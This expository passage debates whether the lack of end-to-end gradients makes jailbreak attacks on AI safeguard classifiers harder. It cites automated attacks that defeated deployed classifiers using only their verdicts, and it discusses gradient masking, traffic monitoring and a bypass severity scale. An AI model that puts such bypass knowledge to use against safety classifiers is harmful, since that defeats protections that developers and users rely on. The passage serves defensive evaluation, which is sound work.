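It is unclear how much of the added difficulty of an attack comes from missing gradients. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But open weights also let people retrain a model or remove its safeguards, and closed services may have better classifiers. AISI attributes most differences in robustness to the effort companies put into their defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

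The opposing argument is that a failed search can persuade a developer that there is nothing to find, when the lack of an end-to-end gradient does not necessarily make a system safe. Davies and colleagues defeated deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI with an automated attack that used only the classifiers' verdicts. Without using an end-to-end gradient, McKenzie and colleagues had already defeated layered safeguards that they built from open models.

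Those who argue that gradient obstacles make attacks harder can reply that the attack on the deployed classifiers took months to develop and ran on accounts that the providers had exempted from bans. AISI itself makes both points and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. On this view, the missing gradient delays attackers and makes them easier to detect, but only if someone monitors the traffic.

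The two sides partly describe different obstacles. Hidden weights slow outsiders but not the developer, who can still attack the whole chain with exact gradients. A masked gradient inside the chain also slows the developer's own tests, and can make a weak classifier look strong to the developer. A developer can therefore keep its weights private and still check for the warning signs of masking, but it would lose the benefit of exact gradients if it tested only through the public interface.

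The difficulty of finding a bypass protects a system only while the bypass stays secret. Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity bypasses in July 2026 that reflects this. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, but gets the full score if it is already public, however long the original search took.
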